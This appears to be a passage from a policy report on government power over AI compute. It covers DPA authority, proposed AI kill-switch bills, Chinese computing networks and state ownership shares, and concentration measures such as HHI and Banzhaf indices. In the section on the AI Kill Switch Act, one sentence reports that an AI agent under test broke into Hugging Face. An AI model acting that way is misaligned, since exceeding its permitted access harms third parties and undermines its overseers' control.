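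The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused to order this, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that lets courts issue supporting orders, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal position under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

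A coder could reasonably mark the first demand as "arguable, probably yes" and the second as "arguable, probably no". If courts allowed the second, technical help would become a clear power, and the United States would have four clear powers, like China. A coder should record both readings, because a single middle score would not show that the answer depends on a future court ruling.

The same distinction affects orders for training compute. A cloud company that already rents out large clusters would find it hard to refuse a priority order for one, because renting them out is its ordinary service. A developer that uses its cluster only for its own models could argue that it doesn't offer that service. The government would then have to rely on its power to allocate "facilities". An order allocating a whole cluster to the Pentagon for a year would come close to the requisition power that Congress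 repealed, and a court might treat it as a requisition.

### Powers proposed for AI

The DPA may change soon. A stopgap budget law extended it to 11 December 2026, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it until 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would lower the code for "ground" from 2 to 1. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so the limit might restrain him less than the code suggests.

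Several American and British proposals would create powers specific to AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, goes furthest of the narrower American bills. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the grounds for an order would be a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

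Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would fill a gap in US powers, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers foreign customers, while a shutdown would cut off everyone. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day, 2,000 times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

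The bill's definitions are much narrower than its title suggests. It covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and only operators that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a model in its first months, when nobody knows its dangers well. The bill also excludes incidents during structured tests. The bill followed a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by an agent that OpenAI was testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill apparently wouldn't have covered that incident, because it happened during a test and the agent used an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November.

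In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal department that could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with violations. These might include model weights, which few other proposals cover. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

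In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security regulations to data centers, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Clause 43 would let ministers give directions to regulated companies. Members of both houses wanted to go further. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a similar proposal from the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. Peers were still tabling amendments to the bill in late August.

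All of these proposals would give governments a veto over AI systems, while the DPA might let them direct those systems, so a coder should record the two powers separately. A leader could still misuse a shutdown power by depriving opponents of their AI.

### When law and practice differ

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the average INEP is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies. They suggest that autocrats may overstep their constitutions without political consequences, or that constitutions around the world have come to resemble one another. Under either explanation, a legal score alone isn't enough to tell which governments face real limits.

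A government without clear legal power can often get its way through pressure. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The threat failed with Anthropic, but other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Chinese regulators have even more leverage. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. They could do the same to an AI developer without citing any law on intelligence or mobilisation.

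Even a government with a clear legal power may be stopped by a court, as Truman was. Rozenshtein expects that a developer facing a DPA order would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. A suspension would protect the developer fairly well against an order to keep supplying a service, but much less against an order to hand over model weights, because the government could copy them before the hearing.

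Staff resignations can also obstruct an order. The DPA excludes contracts of employment, so the president can require a company to do work but can't use the Act to keep its engineers in their jobs. If the people who know how to retrain a model resign, the company may be unable to comply, and it would be hard for outsiders to check a company's claim that it couldn't comply for this reason.

The government may also demand more than suppliers can produce. When President Trump used the DPA in October 2026 to fund more fuel production, an energy adviser told CBS News that American refineries had no spare capacity "regardless of political will" (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Similarly, a priority order for AI chips could move the Pentagon ahead of other customers, but it couldn't immediately increase the supply of chips.

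Foreign governments can also obstruct the use of these powers. In early 2025 Britain reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act, which formally applies abroad, to demand access to Apple users' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British customers instead of building a way around it. The American government objected to Britain using the law abroad, and in August American officials said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

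### An expert score for actual constraint

Since the legal score doesn't capture any of this, a second score should measure whether companies would comply with government orders in practice. Researchers could ask experts on each country one question for each power: if the government demanded this from a major domestic AI company tomorrow, and the company objected, how likely is it that the company would comply within 30 days? Experts would answer on a scale from 0 (almost certainly not) to 4 (almost certainly). A low score means the government faces strong constraints.

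At least five experts per country would be sensible, including company lawyers, former officials and people who have worked in data centers. They should answer separately, without seeing the legal codes, and cite a real case where they can. They should also all rate the same few invented countries, so that researchers can correct for some experts being stricter than others. The Varieties of Democracy project, which rates countries' political institutions, uses both methods.

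Here is how three experts might rate Lorania, the invented country from earlier sections, for orders to a Loranian company:

| Power | In law | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Clear | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Give technical help | None | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Put state orders first | Arguable | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stop serving a customer | None | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
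| Surrender a facility | Clear | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over model weights | Arguable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lorania's government has no legal power to make a company drop a customer, but the experts think it would probably succeed if it tried, perhaps because the company needs its licences renewed. The government has a clear power to requisition a data center, but the experts expect judges or engineers to prevent it from doing so.

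Krippendorff's alpha is a standard way to check whether the experts agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average squared difference between two experts' ratings of the same power, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In each row, one expert differs from the other two by one point, so two of the three pairs have a squared difference of 1 and Dₒ is 0.67. Dₑ is 2.95, which gives an alpha of about 0.77. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends 0.8 for firm conclusions and accepts about 0.67 for tentative ones, so these ratings could support only tentative claims.

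The experts could agree closely and still be wrong, because they may all have read the same reports about the same few disputes. Researchers should also compare the ratings with a record of orders that governments gave and what companies did in response. That record will overrepresent resistance, because court fights make the news and quiet compliance usually doesn't, especially under a gag order.

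## China's national computing network and the state's share

China's government has broad legal powers over its companies, so it may be able to command much more compute than it owns. It has also spent years planning where data centers go, linking them, and building platforms to share their spare capacity. Officials present the result as one national network, but private companies probably own more than half of the AI chips in it.

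### East Data, West Computing

In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to inland regions with cheap land and electricity. Four of its eight hubs serve large populations: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

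The state chooses the hubs and plans the links between them, but companies build many of the data centers. In Inner Mongolia, Huawei has a large campus at Horinger, and the green technology company Envision has opened a park with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* describes further projects that involve ByteDance's cloud business, the chip designer Cambricon and the state-owned operator China Telecom. A chip's location in a national hub therefore says little about who controls it. These are the three main arrangements:

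| Type of center | Who funds it | Who owns the chips | Who schedules the work | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-government | City funds and subsidies | Usually a company that the city owns | That company, sometimes through a city platform | Local firms, universities and agencies |
| Telecom operator | The operator | China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom, all state-owned | The operator | The operator's own models, agencies and businesses |
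| Internet company | The company, sometimes with a private landlord | Usually the company | The company | Its own services and its cloud customers |

Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, is one example of local funding. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that it set up an industrial fund of 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) and has paid out just over half, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. The city also subsidises computing and the electricity used for it.

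The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets the national targets. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for 9,800 exaFLOPS (EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second) of "intelligent computing" by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, after growing 177% in a year. The target is cautious, because reaching it would require growth of only about 40% a year.

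The plan also calls for 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure, or about $113 billion a year. This total covers more than AI chips and probably includes spending by companies, so it is not a state budget for AI chips. Live Trading News cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance will invest a combined $102 billion or so in 2026, nearly as much as the plan's yearly average.

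### Platforms for spare capacity

The government wants users to be able to find idle chips anywhere in the country. Its *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* describes the approach as "market-led, government-promoted". Computing centers give their capacity standard identifiers so that platforms can list it and match it with customers. The plan calls for national, regional and industry platforms by 2026, and for standard connections between most of the country's public computing resources by 2028.

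The platforms monitor much more computing capacity than they can schedule. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the national platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110 EFLOPS. China had 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, so the platform could schedule about 7% of it. By September 2026, MIIT had announced coordinated nationwide monitoring and approved 17 regional nodes, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

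City platforms work mostly as brokers. *Research Report on AI Computing Infrastructure Empowerment* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, gives two examples. Shanghai's platform lists over 18 EFLOPS from state-owned operators and private companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, while the city had about 100 EFLOPS in total. Wuxi's platform connects 20 centers with about 3.6 EFLOPS, but had served only 17 companies, for a total of 24 million yuan ($3.6 million). Listing some of Alibaba's machines on Shanghai's platform doesn't give the city control over the rest.

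### What an official exaFLOPS counts

The H100e measure is based on a chip's speed at 8-bit precision, but Chinese statistics use several other precisions. Shenzhen's targets for 2025, as reported by Shanghai Securities News, are all in EFLOPS, with general computing measured at 32 bits, intelligent computing at 16 bits and supercomputing at 64 bits. The three targets can't meaningfully be added together because their precisions differ.

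Some official comparisons are meaningless because they mix 16-bit and 32-bit figures. A 2023 government plan set a goal of 300 EFLOPS for all computing by 2025, which *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) identifies as a 32-bit figure. Digital China Summit (2025) then reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in early 2025 and called it 35% of the national total, which implies a total of about 2,100 EFLOPS, seven times the goal. The 748 is probably a 16-bit figure, while the 35% probably comes from a 32-bit count or from the 2025 target for that share.

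"Intelligent computing" covers capacity from AI accelerators, but the term is loosely defined. A Beijing Municipal Government glossary defines an intelligent computing center as one with servers built around GPUs, FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure for particular tasks) and similar processors, so old chips and small inference chips count along with the best training chips. The national figures include both private and state-owned machines, but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

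Official bodies also report different totals. For the end of June 2026, MIIT reported 2,185 EFLOPS, while the head of a national data institute gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The total depends heavily on the counting method. For all computing in 2023, CAICT's *Blue Book on Advanced Computing* (2025) gives 230 EFLOPS when it counts facilities and 435 when it counts the servers that suppliers shipped over six years.

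A newspaper on the website of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) labels the June 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS as 16-bit. Converting it to H100e requires dividing by an H100's 16-bit speed, but chipmakers quote two such speeds. The dense speed applies to any calculation, while the sparse speed is twice as high and applies only when half the model's weights are zeros in a particular pattern. The statistics don't show which one local officials report.

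| Assumption | H100 speed at 16 bits | 2,185 EFLOPS in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Officials add up dense speeds | 990 trillion operations a second | 2.2 million |
| Officials add up sparse speeds | 1,980 trillion operations a second | 1.1 million |

The 16-bit label seems right. An H100 does only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so if the figure counted 32-bit operations, China would have 33 million H100e, more than the whole world's stock.

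The dense reading fits the independent estimates better. It converts the official 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 to 1.6 million H100e, which is between Epoch AI's estimates of 1.2 million for legal supply alone and 1.9 million with smuggled chips. The sparse reading gives only 0.8 million, which is possible because some chips were still in warehouses and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them.

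If the official figures measure dense compute, one EFLOPS is worth about 1,000 H100e. The newest figure, from the Bulgarian news report *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 Chasa, 2026), is 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026. That would be about 2.6 million H100e, and the 2030 target of 10,000 EFLOPS would be about 10 million.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

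Researchers can use satellite images to check official numbers for individual sites. In a study that Epoch AI published in November 2026, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, describes how Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in the images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the power supply from that. Four buildings have cooling dense enough for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them are running. Epoch AI estimated the chips inside at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, using Huawei's sales and allowing for a delay between sale and installation. The site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) gave two rough checks on the power estimate.

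In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), analysts judged whether a building was running by looking for the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, for water vapor above the cooling towers, and for parked cars.

| Date | Change | H100e at the site |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First building running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second running | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third running | 81,000 |
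| December 2026 | Fourth running (estimate) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Fifth running (estimate) | 141,000 |

Satellite images don't show the chips, so the estimate depends on how full the racks are. Epoch AI assumed 76%, the reported average for the surrounding district. Huawei's site would have about 107,000 H100e (10% of Colossus 2's capacity) if its three buildings were completely full, and 53,000 (5%) if they were half full.

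The comparison with Colossus 2 also shows how much more power China's older chip technology needs. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports for the American site. It has only 7% of the American site's compute because it uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e. Measuring Chinese data centers by their power supply would therefore greatly overstate their compute.

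Local statistics are another way to test whether official figures count dense or sparse FLOPS. The Next Web cites 143 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for the district, which has 62 computing centers. If that figure is dense, it equals 144,000 H100e, enough to include Huawei's 81,000 and the other centers. If it is sparse, the whole district has only 72,000 H100e, less than Huawei's campus alone, which is possible only if the figure dates from before the third building opened.

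Horinger is smaller than at least one other AI site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e at a campus in the same region run by VNET, a private data center company. ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips.

### The state's share under four definitions

The state's share of China's AI compute depends mostly on how "state" is defined. The ranges below are rough estimates for chips inside China.

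| What counts as the state | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|
| Central and local government bodies, including centers that cities control | 5% to 15% |
| Also state-owned companies, including the three telecom operators | 20% to 40% |
| Also firms with any state shareholding or a party committee | 90% to 100% |
| Any firm the state can legally direct | Nearly 100% |

Nobody publishes ownership figures for government bodies, so the range is a judgement based on indirect evidence. CAICT cites a market estimate that government accounts for 9% of AI computing use, but the share it owns may differ because agencies also rent machines and cities own machines that others use.

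The evidence is better for the telecom operators. In their results for the first half of 2025, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom reported about 61, 77 and 30 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, which together made up 21% of the national total of 788 EFLOPS. But China Mobile and China Telecom included machines that belonged to others, and excluding those lowers the three operators' share to about 13%. Adding the government bodies and an allowance of 2% to 5% for other state-owned companies, such as banks and power companies, brings the state's share to between 20% and 41%.

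The operators' newer announcements are harder to use. China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centers have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 gigawatts. At Horinger's efficiency, that much power could run 3.3 million H100e, more than all of China had in June. Most of that capacity must therefore be for future use or for something other than AI chips.

The third definition brings in Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, which all have party committees. A state fund also took a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. But a party committee in a private company has less authority than one in a state-owned company, where managers must bring major decisions to the committee first. Counting all of ByteDance's chips as the state's because of a 1% stake and a committee would assume the control the measure is supposed to detect.

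The fourth definition, based on the National Intelligence Law, is useful for asking what Beijing could demand, but it makes China's state share nearly 100% regardless of what companies own or do.

Huawei is a borderline case. The second definition excludes it because the company says its employees own it, but it works closely with the state. Including the Horinger campus alone would raise the state's share by about three percentage points.

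The four big internet companies probably hold 40% to 60% of the AI compute in China. In CAICT's market estimate, internet companies account for 53% of use, but some of that is by smaller firms, and large firms also rent from telecom operators. The four companies don't publish chip counts, so dividing the range among them would be guesswork.

### Idle centers and domestic chips

CAICT acknowledges that use varies widely between AI computing centers, and that those led by local governments or state-owned companies in particular should deliver more value. This admission is somewhat more credible because CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes these centers. CAICT also warns officials against rushing into the field together and building duplicate, low-quality projects.

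CAICT says that training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips, and China had only 52 facilities above that size in mid-2026. Many local centers have about 100 petaFLOPS of capacity, or roughly 100 H100e. They can run models or adapt them to local needs, but they are too small to be of much use to a leading developer.

CAICT also reports busy centers, with over 80% use at one in Ningbo and similar occupancy at one in the small city of Lichuan within three months of a new service launching. However, CAICT chose these cases as successes, so they are weak evidence of average use.

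Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an overall utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities, but this may not measure how much their chips are used. Beijing's glossary defines a data center's utilisation as the share of racks that hold equipment. If MIIT uses the same definition, a rack full of switched-off chips counts as fully used, and the figure is compatible with the guess by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino that only 20% of China's chips are active at any moment. The government already knew about underused facilities in 2023, when MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where racks were less than half full.

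China has a serious shortage of AI chips even though some of its chips are idle. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't even satisfy demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Buyers want large clusters of recent chips, which a few hundred older chips in a provincial city can't replace.

Rules on domestic chips add to the demand for Huawei's products. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign chips from projects less than 30% complete. Local plans also favor domestic chips. Guangzhou's draft measures, for example, aim to make the city a national leader in computing on domestic chips by 2027. Chinese designers' share of the domestic accelerator market was already growing before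 the reported order, from 15% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by CAICT.

These rules reduce China's dependence on American suppliers, but they can also make the national network harder to run. Software written for Nvidia chips needs changes before it works well on Huawei's, and different changes for chips from other Chinese designers. A platform with five kinds of chips therefore can't simply send a job to whichever machine is free.

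### How much Beijing commands

Treating China's compute as one state-controlled stock is most justified for purchases and construction. Beijing can hold up imports, as it did with the Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and can decide which chips state-funded centers buy. Companies also need land, power and permits from officials. A firm that refused a direct order from the leadership would risk penalties much more serious than a fine.

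But local governments often pursue their own goals. Guangzhou aims to have 100 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2027 and its own platform to schedule 80 of them. Neighboring Shenzhen had already built or started building 62 EFLOPS by March 2025. National planners had chosen Shaoguan, in the same province, as the area's main cluster. Guangzhou promises in its draft plan to cooperate with Shaoguan, but every city has a reason to keep the investment, tax revenue and prestige for itself.

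Large companies also make important decisions for commercial reasons. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100e of computing power, as much as Huawei's whole Horinger campus. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve its customers and has no current plan to train models on them. The project fits national policy on location and chips, but DeepSeek will choose what runs there unless the government intervenes.

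Poor utilisation shows that Beijing doesn't manage the network well from day to day. It is weaker evidence about whether Beijing could take control of computing power in an emergency, because idle centres owned by cities are the easiest to take over. They have few customers to displace and no private owner to object. The chips at ByteDance or Alibaba would be more valuable, but officials would need the companies' engineers to run them, and taking them would disrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use.

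The state doesn't need those companies' chips for domestic surveillance. If the 110 EFLOPS that the national platform could schedule is a dense 16-bit figure, it equals about 110,000 H100e, about seven times what the state would need to read the whole population's messages. Small local centers could share that work, so it would hardly matter that the computing power is fragmented, though this makes the centers nearly useless for training a frontier model.

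## Measuring how concentrated control is inside one country

An estimate of the state's share of compute divides a country into two parties, the state and everyone else. A fuller measure would also show how many separate parties hold compute and how unequal their holdings are. Concentration matters because a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. The concentration formulas that economists use to judge mergers are a reasonable place to start.

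### The share of the largest holders

The simplest measure is the combined share of the few largest holders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A shorter Epoch AI notice about the same dataset gives about two thirds, up from about 60%. The 71% figure fits the estimates for the individual companies better, since those add up to about 14.25 million H100e out of roughly 20 million sold.

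A combined share doesn't show how equal the holders are. Five companies with 14.2% each have 71% between them, and so do one company with 67% and four with 1%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes the two cases by squaring each holder's percentage share before adding them up:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

The five equal companies contribute about 1,010 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), while the giant and its four small rivals contribute about 4,490. A single owner of everything would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal owners.

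### A rough HHI for American-owned compute

Epoch AI's estimates are detailed enough to calculate a rough HHI for the compute that American companies own at home and abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's totals for the other four hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures of about 850,000 H100e for CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI cloud companies, and 550,000 for xAI.

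About 3.2 million of the world's 20 million H100e belong to "Other" owners, after subtracting these companies' holdings and about 1.2 million Chinese-owned H100e. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these owners include smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories, and the companies behind other governments' AI projects. The table is based on the assumptions that half of this compute is American and that each of its owners is too small to affect the index.

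| Owner | Million H100e | Share of American-owned compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 29.0% | 840 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 20.3% | 412 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 14.5% | 210 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 13.0% | 170 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.8% | 34 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.9% | 24 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3.2% | 10 |
| Half of "Other" | 1.6 | 9.3% | About 0 |
| **Total** | **17.25** | **100%** | **1,700** |

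An HHI of 1,700 corresponds to about six owners with equal shares. If none of the "Other" compute were American, the HHI would be about 2,070, and if all of it were, about 1,420. How the "Other" compute is divided among owners affects the HHI much less. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, so no unlisted owner should be bigger. Even if all 3.2 million H100e of "Other" compute were American and belonged to companies as large as CoreWeave, the HHI would rise only from 1,420 to about 1,500.

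The higher end of the range is more likely. Epoch AI estimates that "Other" owners have roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, and government-backed projects outside the United States brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Those projects could therefore account for more than half of the "Other" compute. Some of the rest may be smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got them through smaller buyers rather than hyperscalers.

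The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, a threshold that falls inside the plausible range of 1,700 to 2,070. But regulators chose that threshold to protect customers from high prices, so it has no special meaning for surveillance or coups.

Use of AI compute was less concentrated than ownership at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running, of which OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half combined.

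### Five firms and one executive

An HHI based on ownership treats each company as an independent decision-maker, so it can miss a government that directs several of them. Suppose five firms, A to E, own 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a country's compute. The HHI is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250.

The Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to study voting, measures how often each party is decisive. To calculate it, list every group of firms that together hold more than half of the compute. A firm has a "swing" in a group if the group would lose its majority without that firm. A and B together hold 55%, so each has a swing. If E joins them, A and B still have swings but E doesn't, because the other two already have a majority. A firm's index is its share of all the swings:

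βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σ ηⱼ,

where ηᵢ is firm i's number of swings.

| Firm | Share of compute | Swings | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 9 | 33% |
| B | 25% | 7 | 26% |
| C | 20% | 5 | 19% |
| D | 15% | 3 | 11% |
| E | 10% | 3 | 11% |

D has 50% more compute than E but the same number of swings, because its extra five points never decide whether a group has a majority. The Shapley–Shubik index, which counts the orders in which firms could join a group, gives similar results of 35%, 27%, 18%, 10% and 10%.

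Now suppose that the country's executive can direct A, C and E. Those three firms act as one party with 60% of the compute, and the HHI becomes

60² + 25² + 15² = 4,450.

Combining two holders raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. Here, the three pairs add 2 × (30 × 20 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 10), or 2,200 points. The Banzhaf result changes even more. The executive has a majority alone, so it has every swing, and B and D have none. Both measures change even though nobody has bought or moved any chips and the table of legal owners is the same.

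### What more than half would decide

Holding most of a country's compute is different from holding most of the votes in a company or parliament, because firms don't vote on how the country uses its chips. A majority could matter in a contest where the side with more AI wins, such as a struggle between attackers and defenders of computer networks. Even then, the executive might not need a majority, because its opponents might not pool their chips. Most other tasks require a certain amount of compute, whatever share of the country's total that is. Reading the messages of 10 million people takes about 116 H100s. A large training run needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one linked cluster, which three separate firms may not be able to provide.

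The Banzhaf index can give absurd results when the threshold is low. The table shows the same country, with A, C and E under the executive, for tasks that need different shares of its compute:

| Compute needed | Executive (60%) | B (25%) | D (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| More than 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At least 75% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

When the task becomes easy enough to need only 5% of the compute, the executive can still do it alone, but its index falls by two thirds because B and D can now do it alone too. The index measures how much a group needs each member, so it works badly for tasks that one party can do alone. It also treats every combination of firms as equally likely, although a law or threat that gets one firm to cooperate will often get the others to cooperate too.

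A researcher should first choose a task and calculate how much compute it needs. The Banzhaf index is useful if the task needs several compute holders to cooperate. For surveillance, listing the parties that could do it alone is enough.

### Control through shareholdings

Firms that look independent may have the same controlling owner. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced shareholdings among multinational companies and found that a small, tightly connected core of mostly financial institutions held much of the control over them.

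An owner can keep control along a chain of companies even as its share of the profits shrinks. Suppose a family owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of firm B. The family is entitled to 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%, of B's profits, but it can win every ordinary shareholder vote at both levels. A researcher who multiplies the percentages would code the family as a minority investor in B. If the holding company also owns 51% of D, the family controls both firms. Counting them as one would raise the HHI in the original five-firm country by 2 × 25 × 15, from 2,250 to 3,000.

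Special voting shares separate control from ownership within a single company. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with a fraction x of the shares has

10x / (10x + 1 − x)

of the votes. With 12% of the shares, the founder has 58% of the votes, and anything above one eleventh is enough for a majority.

Two of the largest owners of AI compute have such shares. As of 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held a clear majority at Meta. These three people could outvote all other shareholders at companies that own about 36% of the world's AI compute. This does not change the HHI, since Google and Meta are still separate holders, but it means that one or two people control each company. A chief executive who gave an outrageous order at a company with scattered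 shareholders would have to worry about the board, whereas Zuckerberg, who is Meta's chief executive, can replace its board.

Governments can also hold special shares. A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. A coder should record a golden share as a veto over those decisions, not as ownership of the company's assets.

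Shareholder votes also work slowly. Shareholders elect directors, who choose managers, who give orders to the people with passwords. In an emergency, the people with passwords may matter more than the shareholders.

### The fewest people who could decide or block

A more direct measure is the size of the smallest deciding group, meaning the fewest people whose agreement would be enough to redirect a stated share of the country's compute. The smallest blocking group is the fewest people who could prevent the redirection by refusing.

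Suppose that redirecting a firm's machines takes the chief executive and some of the firm's senior administrators. A and B each need two of their six administrators, C and D each need one of three, and E needs one of two. The president may or may not have the power to dismiss the chief executives of A, C and E immediately and replace them with loyalists. For simplicity, a replacement only passes on the president's order, so the president counts toward the group but the replacement does not.

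| Compute to redirect | President can replace the chief executives? | Smallest deciding group | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | Yes | 2 | 12 |
| More than 50% | No | 6 | 2 |
| More than 50% | Yes | 5 | 4 |

Without the president's power, the route to a majority that needs the fewest people is through A and B, which takes two chief executives and four administrators. The chief executives of A and C could together block every route, because their firms own half of the compute, which leaves the other three firms short of a majority.

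With that power, the president needs only four administrators to get a majority, two at A and one each at C and E. To block a determined president, the chief executives of B and D and both of E's administrators must all refuse. If B and D would refuse, E's two administrators decide whether the president gets a majority.

The president's power has little effect on the size of the deciding groups, but it makes blocking much harder. To keep the president from getting even 10% of the compute, opponents would have to block all five firms. At firm A, for example, five of the six administrators would have to refuse, because the president needs only two.

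Counting the people who share control can understate how concentrated it is, because rivals are much better than relatives at checking each other. People whom the same person appoints and can dismiss should often count as one. In the UAE, for example, Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, which weakens the case for treating the two companies as independent checks on each other.

AI could also shrink these groups. If AI agents that obey the president took over the administrators' work at A, C and E, the president alone could redirect 60% of the compute.

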